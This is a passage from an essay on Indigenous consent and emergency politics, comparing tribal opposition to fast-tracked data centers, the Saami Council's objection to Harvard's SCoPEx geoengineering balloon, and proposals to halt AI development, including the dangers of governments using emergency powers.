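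Kelly Applegate, natural resources commissioner for the Mille Lacs Band of Ojibwe in Minnesota, lobbied against the bill. In MPR News' *New federal law overhauls project permitting* (2026), Applegate says that tribes do not oppose permitting reform, and that the law could have strengthened historic preservation if tribes had been included in the discussions. The band fears that a proposed nickel mine upstream would damage its water and wild rice, and officials will now review the mine's federal wetland permit under the new rules.

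In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators, environmental law scholars also objected that there had been no hearing or committee report on the bill, and that it created "a fast lane for gas-powered data centers". The day after Trump signed the bill, the ACHP told agencies to follow the new law wherever it conflicts with existing regulations, though the council had not yet decided what guidance to give.

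### Nations that refuse, and nations that might not

Some tribal nations are fighting data centers. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation opposes one at STAMP, an industrial park next to its territory in western New York. The Nation's allies rely on the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy that includes the Seneca, the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. On the treaty's anniversary in November 2026, the Global Justice Ecology Project (2026), in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land*, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to stop the data center permanently.

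A treaty right is a stronger basis for refusing than a chance to comment, because it does not expire after seven or thirty days. But the allies were appealing to a state governor, and Section 106 binds only federal agencies. If a developer needs no federal permit or money, it can build without Section 106 consultation, whether or not there is an emergency. New York has adopted a moratorium, but Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, argues that the moratorium gives an appearance of accountability without the structural change accountability requires.

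In northern New York, the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council has formally opposed very large data centers on or near Akwesasne. *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* (Rickert, 2026) lists the council's concerns as health, water, air, energy use and cultural resources. These concerns don't depend on any opinion about superintelligence.

Other nations may decide differently. News From The States' *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects* (2026) reports that developers are looking to Native nations for sites. A tribal government that leased out land could earn money and set its own conditions on water, power and jobs, which it cannot do when a neighboring town owns the land. For example, in the fall of 2025 the city of Page, Arizona, approved a land sale that could lead to a data center. The federal government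 founded Page in the 1950s for the builders of the Glen Canyon Dam, on land it had obtained from the Navajo Nation in an exchange.

A developer's interest does not show that a tribe has consented, and a tribal council's agreement would not prove that its members agreed. But if consent matters, tribes must also be free to say yes, and a national moratorium like the one Sanders proposed would take that choice away.

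### The best defense of haste

If China's government gained a decisive lead in AI, it might use that lead to dominate other countries militarily and spread its methods of surveillance and censorship. Americans would have no vote on this, and tribes would have no court like Wang's in which to object. If giving tribes a week to comment instead of a year prevented that outcome, they might be better off. This defense of haste is harder for Whyte to dismiss than a simple appeal to economic growth, because the haste is meant to protect the institutions through which people can refuse.

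The delays are also real. Fourteen years after planners decided that Nebraska needed the Sandhills line, the utility still relied on diesel generators at times of high demand. People outside the AI and oil industries want faster permits too. Pete Wyckoff of the climate group Evergreen Action told MPR News that federal permitting had been a big barrier to building the power lines that wind and solar farms need.

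The defense needs to show that consulting tribes causes much of the delay. Steel and colleagues would demand very strong evidence for this, and Barrington's figures suggest that it doesn't. Federal agencies review about 120,000 projects a year under Section 106, and 98 percent of the reviews end with a finding of no harm. In a survey by the manufacturers' own trade association, 2.5 percent of respondents named Section 106 as their longest approval. State preservation offices received $62.15 million in federal grants for 101,200 reviews in 2025, or about $614 per review. More money for staff might save time without reducing anyone's say in the reviews.

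These figures make it doubtful that the race with China depends on how long a tribe has to reply to a letter, but they aren't conclusive. Barrington was campaigning against the bill, and the remaining 2 percent is still about 2,400 projects a year, perhaps including some of the largest. Agencies also can't tell in advance which projects will fall in that 2 percent.

Fear of a less scrupulous rival is also a weak reason to hurry because Chinese planners can fear the United States in the same way. Each country then treats the other's haste as evidence that it must hurry too. If China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, American haste could help start the race it is meant to win. And if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, building it first would protect nobody.

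### The five questions put to the race

Trump called the energy shortage an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but his response has clear precedents in the Cold War dams that flooded Seneca and Lakota land. The Tonawanda Seneca and the Rosebud Sioux, who are Lakota, now object to projects that the government or developers say are needed for power or technology. Neither of Trump's 2025 orders mentions tribes or the dams.

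Officials use urgency to excuse harm here in both ways Whyte describes. Burgum's remark that the country cannot wait resembles the activist's claim that there was no time to argue about social justice. More often, officials talk about unnecessary delays without mentioning what the reviews protect. In Nebraska, the Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged that the affected area probably contained places of religious or cultural significance to tribes, but it stopped consulting the tribes anyway.

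Tribes did nothing to cause a shortage of electricity or a rivalry with China, but they could lose burial grounds and ceremonial places that no payment can replace. BAAJA weakened the protection of sacred places while protecting households from higher electricity bills. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026), the law requires new AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add.

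The government planned to consult industry before offering federal land for data centers, but it asked tribes about the emergency procedures only after announcing them. BAAJA is more democratic, since elected representatives voted for it. But tribal nations have their own governments, and nine national and regional tribal organizations had asked Congress to remove the changes to Section 106.

The race is openly about keeping power, because its purpose is to extend an American lead. AI companies would get land, loans and faster permits, and federal officials would gain authority over tribes. Under the October text of BAAJA, a single official could decide that a project matters more than a sacred place.

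## Solar geoengineering and the Saami refusal

Tribal nations fought power lines and data centers near their own land, but the Saami Council has judged a measure meant for the whole planet. In 2021 the Council, a federation of Saami organizations in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, asked Harvard University to abandon an experiment related to solar geoengineering, a proposed way to cool the Earth. The Council's letters do not concern AI, but they show what one Indigenous organization objected to when other people proposed to manage a global emergency.

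### How to dim the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spread tiny particles, such as droplets of sulfuric acid, about 12 miles up, where no rain washes them out. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so. Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, cites cost estimates from a few billion dollars a year to the low tens of billions, compared with trillions a year for replacing fossil fuels.

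A single large state could therefore afford to cool the planet without anyone else's agreement, so this is a natural example of the unilateralist's curse. The side effects could include ozone loss, failed monsoons and drought, and some regions would suffer more than others. Suddenly stopping the spraying would cause what researchers call termination shock, in which much of the warming it had masked would quickly return because the greenhouse gases would still be in the air.

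David Keith, one of the Harvard professors behind the experiment, wants to combine geoengineering with deep cuts in emissions to give societies more time to replace fossil fuels and adapt. Others argue, as some do in the AI race, that a rival will do it anyway. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, put geoengineering in his climate plan and claimed that China would do it within decades.

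### Whyte on the lesser of two evils

Whyte published two papers on solar geoengineering in 2012, years before his essay on crisis epistemology. *Now This!* concerns Indigenous sovereignty and the governance of research. The other is a book chapter on consent, and the legal blog Turtle Talk gives its abstract in *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*.

The chapter criticizes what Whyte considers arguably the main argument for early research. According to this argument, countries are cutting emissions too slowly, and geoengineering, though an evil, may be a lesser one than unchecked warming, so scientists should start studying it. Whyte argues that this reasoning can invalidate any objection Indigenous peoples might raise, because anyone who opposes the research appears to be choosing climate disaster. The argument also leaves out any third option, and the question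 of who let things get so bad that only two were left. Whyte adds that people have used similar arguments throughout history to silence Indigenous peoples.

He also examined the few existing proposals for consulting them, all of which would hold the consultation after scientists had planned the research or even begun it. "Consent or dissent after the fact is meaningless," he writes. He wants Indigenous peoples to help design the process by which they give or refuse consent, and researchers to treat them as sovereigns of their territories.

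Lesser-evil reasoning can be right, since people sometimes have only two bad options, but Whyte gives a good reason to ask who decided what the options were. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to argue for risking nuclear war to prevent extinction, and someone living near a targeted data center would have had no part in deciding that those were the only options.

In *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* (2018), Whyte questions how geoengineering is debated. At a workshop in Montana in 2010, he had the impression that participants wanted to know whether Indigenous peoples would accept the research, partly because the answer would help one side or the other. He thinks that many Indigenous people would not treat geoengineering as a separate topic. For example, he quotes an Alaska Native person who told researchers that 85 percent of their communities were on the coast. The Bureau of Indian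 Affairs had put many villages there because barges could easily deliver freight. Cooling the planet would respond to the rising sea but not to the decision to put villages beside it. Whyte wants the debate to include remedies that Indigenous peoples have sought for generations, such as respect for their treaties and self-determination.

He sees two obstacles to meaningful consent. Indigenous peoples are not members of the United Nations, and many have no government that other states recognize. They also never agreed to the political order in which the choice about geoengineering arose. Whyte admits that everybody makes choices under conditions they did not choose, but he thinks domination is different. He does not explain when domination makes consent invalid. If it always did, Indigenous peoples under domination could never validly consent, which would hardly respect their self-determination.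 His 2012 requirement is easier to apply, because we can check whether people helped set the terms on which others sought their consent.

Whyte also emphasizes that Indigenous people disagree about the technology. In the 2009 Anchorage Declaration, Indigenous representatives called geoengineering a "false solution", but a 2012 UN report found that some communities saw value in computer modeling and laboratory work. *An Indigenous perspective on climate engineering* (2025), written by Indigenous and non-Indigenous researchers, calls for exploring new approaches to climate risk alongside Indigenous organizations.

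### A balloon over Sápmi

Harvard's project was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The Keutsch Group, lead scientist Frank Keutsch's laboratory, describes the plan on its website. A balloon with propellers would rise about 20 kilometers and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. Instruments would then measure changes in a plume about a kilometer long. The team wanted to improve computer models, which it thought might be making geoengineering look too good.

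The first flight, planned for June 2021, would not have carried the equipment for releasing particles, according to the Keutsch Group. The team only wanted to test the balloon's steering, power, navigation and communications. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was to launch it from a site near Kiruna in Sápmi, the Saami homeland. The team chose the company for its experience and because it was available that summer. The likely landing sites were also in "extremely low population areas", which is sensible for safety. But land with few people on it can still belong to someone, as at the Nevada nuclear test site, and the Saami graze reindeer across much of northern Sweden.

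The researchers did not consult the Saami. Oksanen's *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) recounts that the Saami Council heard about the flight in February 2021 from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which campaigns against geoengineering. The researchers and Harvard's advisory committee had planned to invite public comment once the tests involved particles, as Dunleavy reports in *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. They could reasonably think that an equipment test needed less discussion, but under this plan they would have chosen the method and flown the balloon before asking anyone in Sweden, a sequence Whyte had criticized nine years earlier.

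On February 24 the Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee. The Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* summarizes their objections, including the risk of "catastrophic consequences" and the lack of consultation with the Saami or Swedish society. Oksanen adds that they criticized the committee for consisting almost entirely of people from the United States and feared that geoengineering would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Under the committee's draft rules, no single research project should have to answer for such wider effects. The Council replied that SCoPEx "cannot be treated like other research" and should not proceed without full global consensus.

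The Saami Council objected to the balloon test as a first step that would make the technology seem legitimate. It did not claim that the balloon was dangerous. *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, its petition later that year, accepted that the testing might have "no or minor impacts" on the surrounding environment. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Council's vice president, said that it had reacted "instinctively" because the Saami believe humans should adapt to nature, and because the thinking behind geoengineering had caused the climate crisis.

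### Who cancelled the flight

The Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) said in early March that the company would make the final decision. It cancelled the flight on March 31. The Jakarta Post's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the company had spoken to experts, stakeholders and Harvard, and that it described scientists as divided. The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed* quotes the company as acting "in agreement with Harvard". The university's advisory committee had separately recommended public engagement in Sweden before the flight, and the researchers supported this.

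The Saami Council therefore influenced the decision but could not veto it. It succeeded because a company and a university were willing to stop. This fell short of free, prior and informed consent, which would have required the researchers to get an answer from the Saami before choosing the site.

In a June letter that 35 Indigenous groups co-signed, the Council asked Harvard to end the project everywhere. The team suspended its work in 2023 without ever flying the balloon. In March 2024, Shaw and Stock announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, although Harvard would continue other research on solar geoengineering. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that any future flight of the balloon platform involve robust engagement with people near the launch site. The Saami Council welcomed the end of the project and hoped it would set a precedent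 for including Indigenous peoples.

Oksanen compares SCoPEx with an Australian cloud-brightening experiment near the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers there obtained the consent of the local Indigenous organization, which sent an observer, and the experiment went ahead. This fits Whyte's claim that consent can be the faster way. But the Australian technique was different and more local, and Larsson Blind's remarks suggest that the Saami Council would have refused no matter how early Harvard had asked.

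Consent can also be incomplete. In 2012, one of two Haida village councils on the islands of Haida Gwaii, in British Columbia, approved an experiment that fertilized the ocean with iron. Many Haida people rejected the experiment and felt that the council had not represented the majority's opinion.

### The victims of ignorance

Keutsch and his colleagues had a strong case that the physical risk was small. The experiment would have released two kilograms of calcium carbonate, a common ingredient of toothpaste, and any later sulfate test would have used less than an airliner emits in a minute of flight. But the Council had largely conceded this point. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), who served on the advisory committee, note that SCoPEx would have been the world's first outdoor experiment of its kind in the stratosphere. Both sides therefore had reason to care more about the precedent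 than about the material released.

Supporters of research also argue that failing to do it could hurt people. Whyte quotes a paper in which Joshua Horton and David Keith argue that scientists are morally obliged to study geoengineering for the sake of poor countries, because warming will hurt those countries most and nothing else seems able to reduce the near-term damage as effectively. Horton and Keith write that stopping research would lead to "assured suffering". The climate scientist Ken Caldeira told Dunleavy that the world may someday urgently need geoengineering. If a government facing deadly heat waves decided to start spraying, its neighbors would be safer if somebody had already studied the effect on their monsoon.

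"Assured" is too strong, since research might show that the technology is too dangerous to use. Risse, a Harvard philosopher, draws on work by Britta Clark to point out that people who want geoengineering because rich countries won't cut their emissions have to explain why those same countries would use it to help the poor. Likewise, if its opponents trust governments to cut emissions in time, they have less reason to expect those governments to misuse geoengineering.

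Risse still supports the research. He thinks Harvard should have told the Council that it respectfully disagreed, found another location, and given Indigenous thought a larger role in its decisions. This would have respected the Council's claim over Sápmi but not its claim that nobody should do such research anywhere.

The worldwide claim is harder to assess. Nobody can keep particles in the stratosphere away from their own land, so the Saami would gain little from a right to refuse only local spraying. But a farmer in Bangladesh might want the research to continue, and the Council does not represent that farmer. It doesn't clearly represent every Saami person either, since the Saami also have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. And if research had to wait for full global consensus, a single country could block it indefinitely.

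### Private firms and new bans

When SCoPEx ended, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that responsible researchers would leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" if they held back (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Some private firms have gone ahead. In 2022 the American company Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico without permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million to develop its own particles and equipment. But both companies started before Harvard ended the experiment, so its decision did not create them.

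In May 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, also announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. In January 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published an explainer on the problems of justice that such technologies could raise in the Arctic.

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida made it a felony in June 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. The Saami Council opposes the technology for different reasons, and neither law gives Indigenous peoples a say in whether the ban continues. A government can thus ban something an Indigenous people opposes without giving them more control over their future.

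### The five questions put to solar geoengineering

Some supporters emphasize precedent. Keith has cited Aboriginal people's use of fire to show that humans have long altered their surroundings on purpose. Whyte agrees that Indigenous peoples shaped their landscapes, but he rejects the comparison if it treats all such changes as alike. He sees a closer precedent in colonial governments' rapid transformation of Indigenous land and waters. The Saami Council calls human control of the atmosphere "completely new and foreign".

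The SCoPEx team was not especially hasty, since it promised not to fly without the advisory committee's approval and accepted the delay. The urgency is in the argument for solar geoengineering, which holds that warming leaves no better choice. People could one day use that argument to justify spraying before anyone understood the effects.

If a country did spray aerosols, people who had emitted very little could lose their rain. They are also likely to suffer most from warming, so a refusal puts them at risk too. None of them could consent individually, and many have no government that would speak for them. The state or company in charge would gain the power to set the world's temperature, and fossil fuel producers might be able to keep selling fuel for longer.

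### Adding an intervention and imposing a stop

A halt to AI and solar geoengineering are both drastic responses to a global danger, but a halt to AI is closer to what the Saami Council demanded, and the AI companies are in Harvard's position. The Council wanted scientists to stop while their work was still harmless, because of where it might lead, and to resume only if the world agreed. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence likewise makes public support a condition of going ahead, and MIRI wants to ban some AI research long before it produces anything dangerous.

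Refusal also has different effects in the two cases. The Saami Council's successful objection kept a balloon from flying. If a country refuses to join an AI halt, its developers can keep working toward a superintelligence that nobody elsewhere can effectively refuse. A Saami herder who wanted nothing to do with it could not avoid its consequences, just as she could not avoid the effects of solar geoengineering.

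It is not always clear whether a measure adds an intervention or removes one. Companies are already developing AI, so a hospital that has planned around next year's models might see the halt as the intervention. Forgoing geoengineering is not neutral either, because emissions are still warming the atmosphere. Whyte would be suspicious of anyone who treated present conditions as a fair starting point. It is more useful to ask what a measure does to people who reject it. The Council's demand would deny supporters of geoengineering a technology they have never had. An AI halt would likewise deny superintelligence to people who want it, but MIRI's version would also restrict chips, jobs and research that people already have.

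Using force to impose the halt makes it more like geoengineering. People near a bombed data center, like people under a dimmed sky, would suffer the effects of a decision others made for them. The attackers would defend the strike as the lesser evil, and under MIRI's draft any review would come too late to save the people it killed. One difference is that a government could avoid the strike by shutting down the data center, but no government could exempt its people from a change to the whole stratosphere.

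This likeness applies to the strike, though, and a person can support a halt without supporting every way of enforcing it. If a country began spraying after a deadly heat wave and its neighbors bombed the airfields to protect their monsoon, someone could agree with the Saami Council that nobody should spray and still condemn the bombing. The Council pursued its own worldwide halt with letters, a petition and a public webinar, which helped stop a university experiment. Such methods would probably not stop a government that expected superintelligence to protect it from its enemies, and supporters of force would say this is the case they have in mind.

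## What the halt proposals share: decisions by a few in the name of everyone

The Saami Council spoke for its own members and wanted researchers to wait until the rest of the world had agreed. People who want to halt AI usually claim to speak for the whole world from the start. Yudkowsky writes about everyone on Earth, MIRI's draft treaty invokes the safety of all life, and Sanders talks about humanity's future.

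A critic could object that in most of the halt proposals, a few people decide that humanity is in danger and choose the remedy for everyone. They draw on the history of states and armies and pick something that a handful of governments, or a single company, could carry out. The billions of people they are acting for find out afterwards, if at all. If the remedy kills some of those people, its supporters can answer that everyone would have died without it.

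Whyte has not accused the halt proposals of letting a few people decide for everyone, and most of the critics whose work supports that charge were writing about films, climate change or philanthropy. The charge applies almost perfectly to a pivotal act and least to the Future of Life Institute's statement, which would keep superintelligence banned until the public wanted it.

### Does "humanity" hide who is to blame?

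*Earth beyond repair*, by Gergan, Smith and Vasudevan, compares American disaster films with geologists' proposals for the Anthropocene, a suggested epoch in which humans have transformed the planet. The films feature floods, nuclear war and overpopulation. By imagining a "universal human frailty", the films avoid blaming anyone in particular. They also set the apocalypse in the present or the future, although some peoples have already lived through the destruction of their world.

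Some warnings about AI have the same fault. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention who is building the AI, so Sam Altman, whose company was building it, could sign without accepting any blame.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in academic writing. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 results, which they cut to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about existential risk from AI. Few of the 81 considered politics or the power of big technology companies. But they included only peer-reviewed papers, and most proposals for a halt have appeared in essays, books and draft laws.

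Those proposals assign blame much more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a race among companies and quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A commentary in Fortune (2026) calling for governments to control or eliminate advanced AI chips tells readers that they can't rely on AI companies to protect them. Naming the companies is the opposite of what Gergan and colleagues criticize, so the defenders are right on this point.

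Still, the blame can become vague again when the proposals explain why the companies race. MIRI's draft says that those who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem, and that Elon Musk takes part because he believes the race would go on without him. This is probably fair, but it lets every company blame the race on others.

States may share the blame with companies. Rendall and colleagues expect that states seeking more international influence will be behind the most powerful AIs, and will want them to serve national interests rather than humanity's. If so, a council of the United States and China would be policing a danger that its members had helped create.

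Blaming the right people also doesn't settle who should choose the remedy. The US government could have been right about the Soviet threat and still have owed the fishing peoples at Celilo Falls a say in the response.

### When "everyone" is accurate

If a superintelligence would kill every person alive, it is accurate to say that it threatens everyone. This is a good reply to people who dislike talk of a single humanity. Saying that climate change threatens us all may hide the fact that it threatens some people far more than others, but nobody would survive an extinction.

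In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that worrying about extinction can make people callous about lesser disasters. Longtermists give great weight to the trillions of people who may live in the future. By this reasoning, Crary writes, cutting the risk of extinction by a fraction of a percentage point could justify almost anything, including steps that killed millions of people today. Longtermists also treat climate change as less urgent because it probably won't kill everyone, though it is already killing people, and the harm falls mostly on racialized and Indigenous groups.

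The case for a halt doesn't depend on longtermism, because the eight billion people alive now are reason enough to prevent extinction. But Crary's worry about extreme measures still applies. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was willing to accept a large chance of more than a billion deaths, without needing future generations to justify it.

The word "everyone" is less accurate when people use "existential risk" to mean more than extinction. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, from the CAPAS research center in Heidelberg, objects that this definition could turn any politics that stood in the way of a high-tech utopia into a threat. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) supports research on global catastrophes but similarly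 argues that the field has defined its subject by a moral view most people don't hold.

Bostrom counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. A permanent halt could therefore be one, because humanity would never get whatever a safe superintelligence might have given it. Most people don't want AI to kill them, but they disagree about what humanity's potential is, and nobody can speak for all of them on that question.

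A danger that everyone shares doesn't give anyone authority over the rest. A doctor may be right that forty patients have the same fatal disease, but still needs each patient's consent to operate.

Critics have not solved this problem either. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, calls for collective decisions and consent across the planet, perhaps through a planetary government, but concedes that people still have to invent the institutions for this.

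### What free, prior and informed consent requires

The United Nations (2007) set out this standard in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a General Assembly resolution that does not bind states as a treaty would. Its requirements depend on the proposed action.

| Action | What the Declaration requires |
|---|---|
| Moving an Indigenous people off its land | Free, prior and informed consent, fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return |
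| Storing hazardous materials on its land | Free, prior and informed consent |
| Adopting a law or regulation that may affect it | Consultation in good faith to obtain that consent first |
| Approving a project that affects its land or resources | Consultation in good faith to obtain consent first |
| Military activity on its land | Its free agreement or request, or a relevant public interest, with consultation beforehand |

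The wording on laws and projects is ambiguous, because it could allow a government to consult in order to obtain consent, fail to get it, and go ahead anyway. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) gives a stricter reading that requires consent for any measure likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land.

Consent is free if nobody threatens or manipulates the people concerned, and if they choose their own representatives and help decide how the consultation will work. It is prior if planners involve them while still designing the project and give them time to decide in their own way. It is informed if planners explain, in a language the people understand, how large and how reversible the project is and what harm it could do. Consent belongs to the people as a whole, so no individual can give it for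 them, and they must have chances to review it later.

A state's signature on an AI treaty would not meet this standard for the Indigenous peoples living within that state. The Declaration requires governments to consult them "through their own representative institutions", and a national parliament is not one of those, even if Indigenous citizens vote for it.

People can take part in a decision without agreeing to it. Norway's Supreme Court confused the two in a case involving the Saami reindeer herder Jovsset Ánte Sara. It cited the Saami parliament's participation in support of its ruling, although the parliament had not consented. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples warned that using participation this way could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all.

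But the standard would not give every Indigenous people a veto over a halt. A measure that applies to a whole society may still require their consent if it affects them in ways it doesn't affect others. A ban on the largest training runs would probably affect a Navajo family much as it would other families in Arizona. A monitored data center on Navajo land would affect the Navajo in particular, so it might require their consent. Indigenous peoples themselves should have a major role in judging whether a measure affects them in this way.

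Governments can also override a refusal in exceptional cases. Under Article 46 of the Declaration, they may limit these rights if strictly necessary to protect the rights of others and meet the "most compelling requirements of a democratic society". Preventing extinction is about as compelling as a purpose can be, but the government would still have to show that the measure was necessary and proportionate. In a 2014 case brought by the Tsilhqot'in Nation, the Supreme Court of Canada also required the government to consult first and to have a purpose that is compelling from the Indigenous community's perspective as well as the public's.

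Supporters of an emergency halt might be able to meet this test, but they would have to make their case to the people a halt would affect, and none of the proposals requires that. The test would be harder to meet with an airstrike on Indigenous land, because consulting the people there could give the operator time to move the chips.

### Nobody agreed to the race

Supporters of a halt can apply the demand for consent to AI companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in New Delhi that governments were letting private firms "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

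The odds are close to those of Russian roulette, in which a player with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17 percent chance of dying. In 2023 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. In a survey that year of people at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are guesses, but well-informed people made them, and the companies have kept building AI.

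The Indigenous standard of consent strengthens this argument. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent in three situations, including when a project puts a people's existence at risk. The court did not have AI in mind, but a superintelligence that could kill everyone would put every Indigenous people's existence at risk. Governments have let companies work toward one without seeking any Indigenous people's consent. The companies would also struggle to obtain informed consent from anyone, because they can't reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it.

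So the demand for consent applies to AI companies first. A critic who insists that everyone agree to a halt, but doesn't ask who agreed to the race to build AI, gives the companies an unfair advantage just because they have already started.

The risk that AI developers create doesn't exempt the people who want to stop them from respecting everyone else's rights. If a man is about to set fire to an apartment building, a neighbor may tackle him without asking the tenants first. But the neighbor may not drive a truck through somebody's bedroom to reach him if there is another way in. The tenants' right not to burn justifies the rescue, and their other rights limit how the neighbor carries it out. A ban on large training runs mostly restrains the people creating the risk, but cutting off another country's chips or bombing its data center would also harm others.

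Companies could also object that consent is the wrong test. Airlines and power plants put strangers at risk without asking each one for permission. Societies use laws and regulators to decide which risks are small enough or worth taking. This answer is reasonable if the risk from AI is small. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

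A person can reasonably refuse to let a stranger gamble with their life even if they can't prove the odds are bad. But someone who wants to kill people to prevent the gamble needs much better evidence. Under the proposals that allow force, a few governments would decide whether that evidence was good enough.

### What governments do with emergency powers

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, calls leaders' habit of grabbing power in a crisis the "stomp reflex". *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarizes his argument that politicians have often done this and that citizens should be wary. It also reports fears that strict rules from the COVID-19 pandemic could become permanent. Kemp takes catastrophes seriously but distrusts exceptional measures to prevent them. He and Cremer list the dangers of such measures among the problems existential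 risk researchers need to address.

About nine in ten constitutions let a government declare a state of emergency, which usually gives the executive more power. According to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, at least 137 countries were under one at some point between 1985 and 2014. They also found that where declaring an emergency was easier, governments did so more often over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil.

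Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful emergencies more often followed political turmoil than natural disasters. Surprisingly, they were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Perhaps some governments skip the vote when they expect to lose it, though a correlation can't show this.

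Most declarations were therefore lawful, which gives some support to people who think governments can handle such powers. But a lawful emergency can still do great harm, and the 13 percent figure includes only breaches of the constitution.

Emergency powers don't appear to save lives in natural disasters either. Between 1990 and 2011, disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, such as dissolving parliament, censoring the press and seizing property. This comparison covers 122 countries and up to 1,511 observations, and controls for the number of people each disaster affected, income and form of government. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the pattern.

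The pattern was the same whether or not the government had actually declared an emergency. That counts against the obvious explanation, that leaders abused their powers instead of rescuing people, and suggests these countries may differ in some other way that makes disasters deadlier. A halt to AI also differs from a rescue, because suspending people's rights might well help a government find hidden chips but does little to get survivors out of a collapsed building.

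Supporters of a halt can answer that they want laws and treaties, not emergency decrees. This is a good defense of Sanders's bills, which would need an ordinary vote in Congress, but a weaker one of MIRI's draft. No court or parliament would have authority over the two governments on the draft's council, whereas opponents of a president who declares an unlawful emergency can at least appeal to the constitution.

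Supporters of a halt could also argue that the danger justifies emergency powers. *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) disputes Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace's claim that states would never be justified in using authoritarian emergency powers against climate change. Most people would probably accept such powers if they were the only way to prevent extinction, but the evidence from natural disasters gives them a reason to ask whether the powers would work.

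Some campaigns for emergency action start outside governments and companies. *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) discusses ACT UP, a group that formed in the 1980s when AIDS was killing many people and the US government was doing little about it. Its members insisted that AIDS was an emergency and protested against officials and drug companies. Many campaigners for an AI halt are also outsiders who want companies and governments to protect the public. The Fortune commentary, for example, tells "we, the people" to demand it.

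But ACT UP was fighting for people who were already dying and wanted treatment, while a halt would restrict what other people can do. When climate activists wanted governments to declare an emergency, writers at openDemocracy warned them that good intentions were not enough and that they had to argue for a response with "more democracy". The same advice would suit campaigners for an AI halt.

### Rules that people agree on beforehand

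Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who has written about torture and nuclear weapons, argues that people can think and still act very fast if they deliberate in advance and put their conclusions into laws and procedures. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, she says that governments often falsely claim to have no time to deliberate.

Honig describes the examples in Scarry's 2011 book, *Thinking in an Emergency*. Fewer people die in societies that train ordinary people in CPR, because bystanders who have practiced don't wait for an expert. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, have contracts to help each other in floods, fires and droughts. The contracts specify who will bring what, so that people don't all bring shovels when someone also needs a rope, and the communities hold exercises every year. Switzerland committed to providing a nuclear shelter for every inhabitant. The United States built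 elaborate shelters for its leaders but decided that shelters for everybody else were impractical.

Scarry also shows how far an emergency's effects can reach. In an excerpt on Amnesty International USA's website, she describes children in a South Indian hill town who used to walk to school two by two. They had to stop in June 1975, when Indira Gandhi suspended the right of assembly, because their line now counted as an assembly. Elsewhere in the country, the government detained thousands of people without charge and sterilized many of them against their will.

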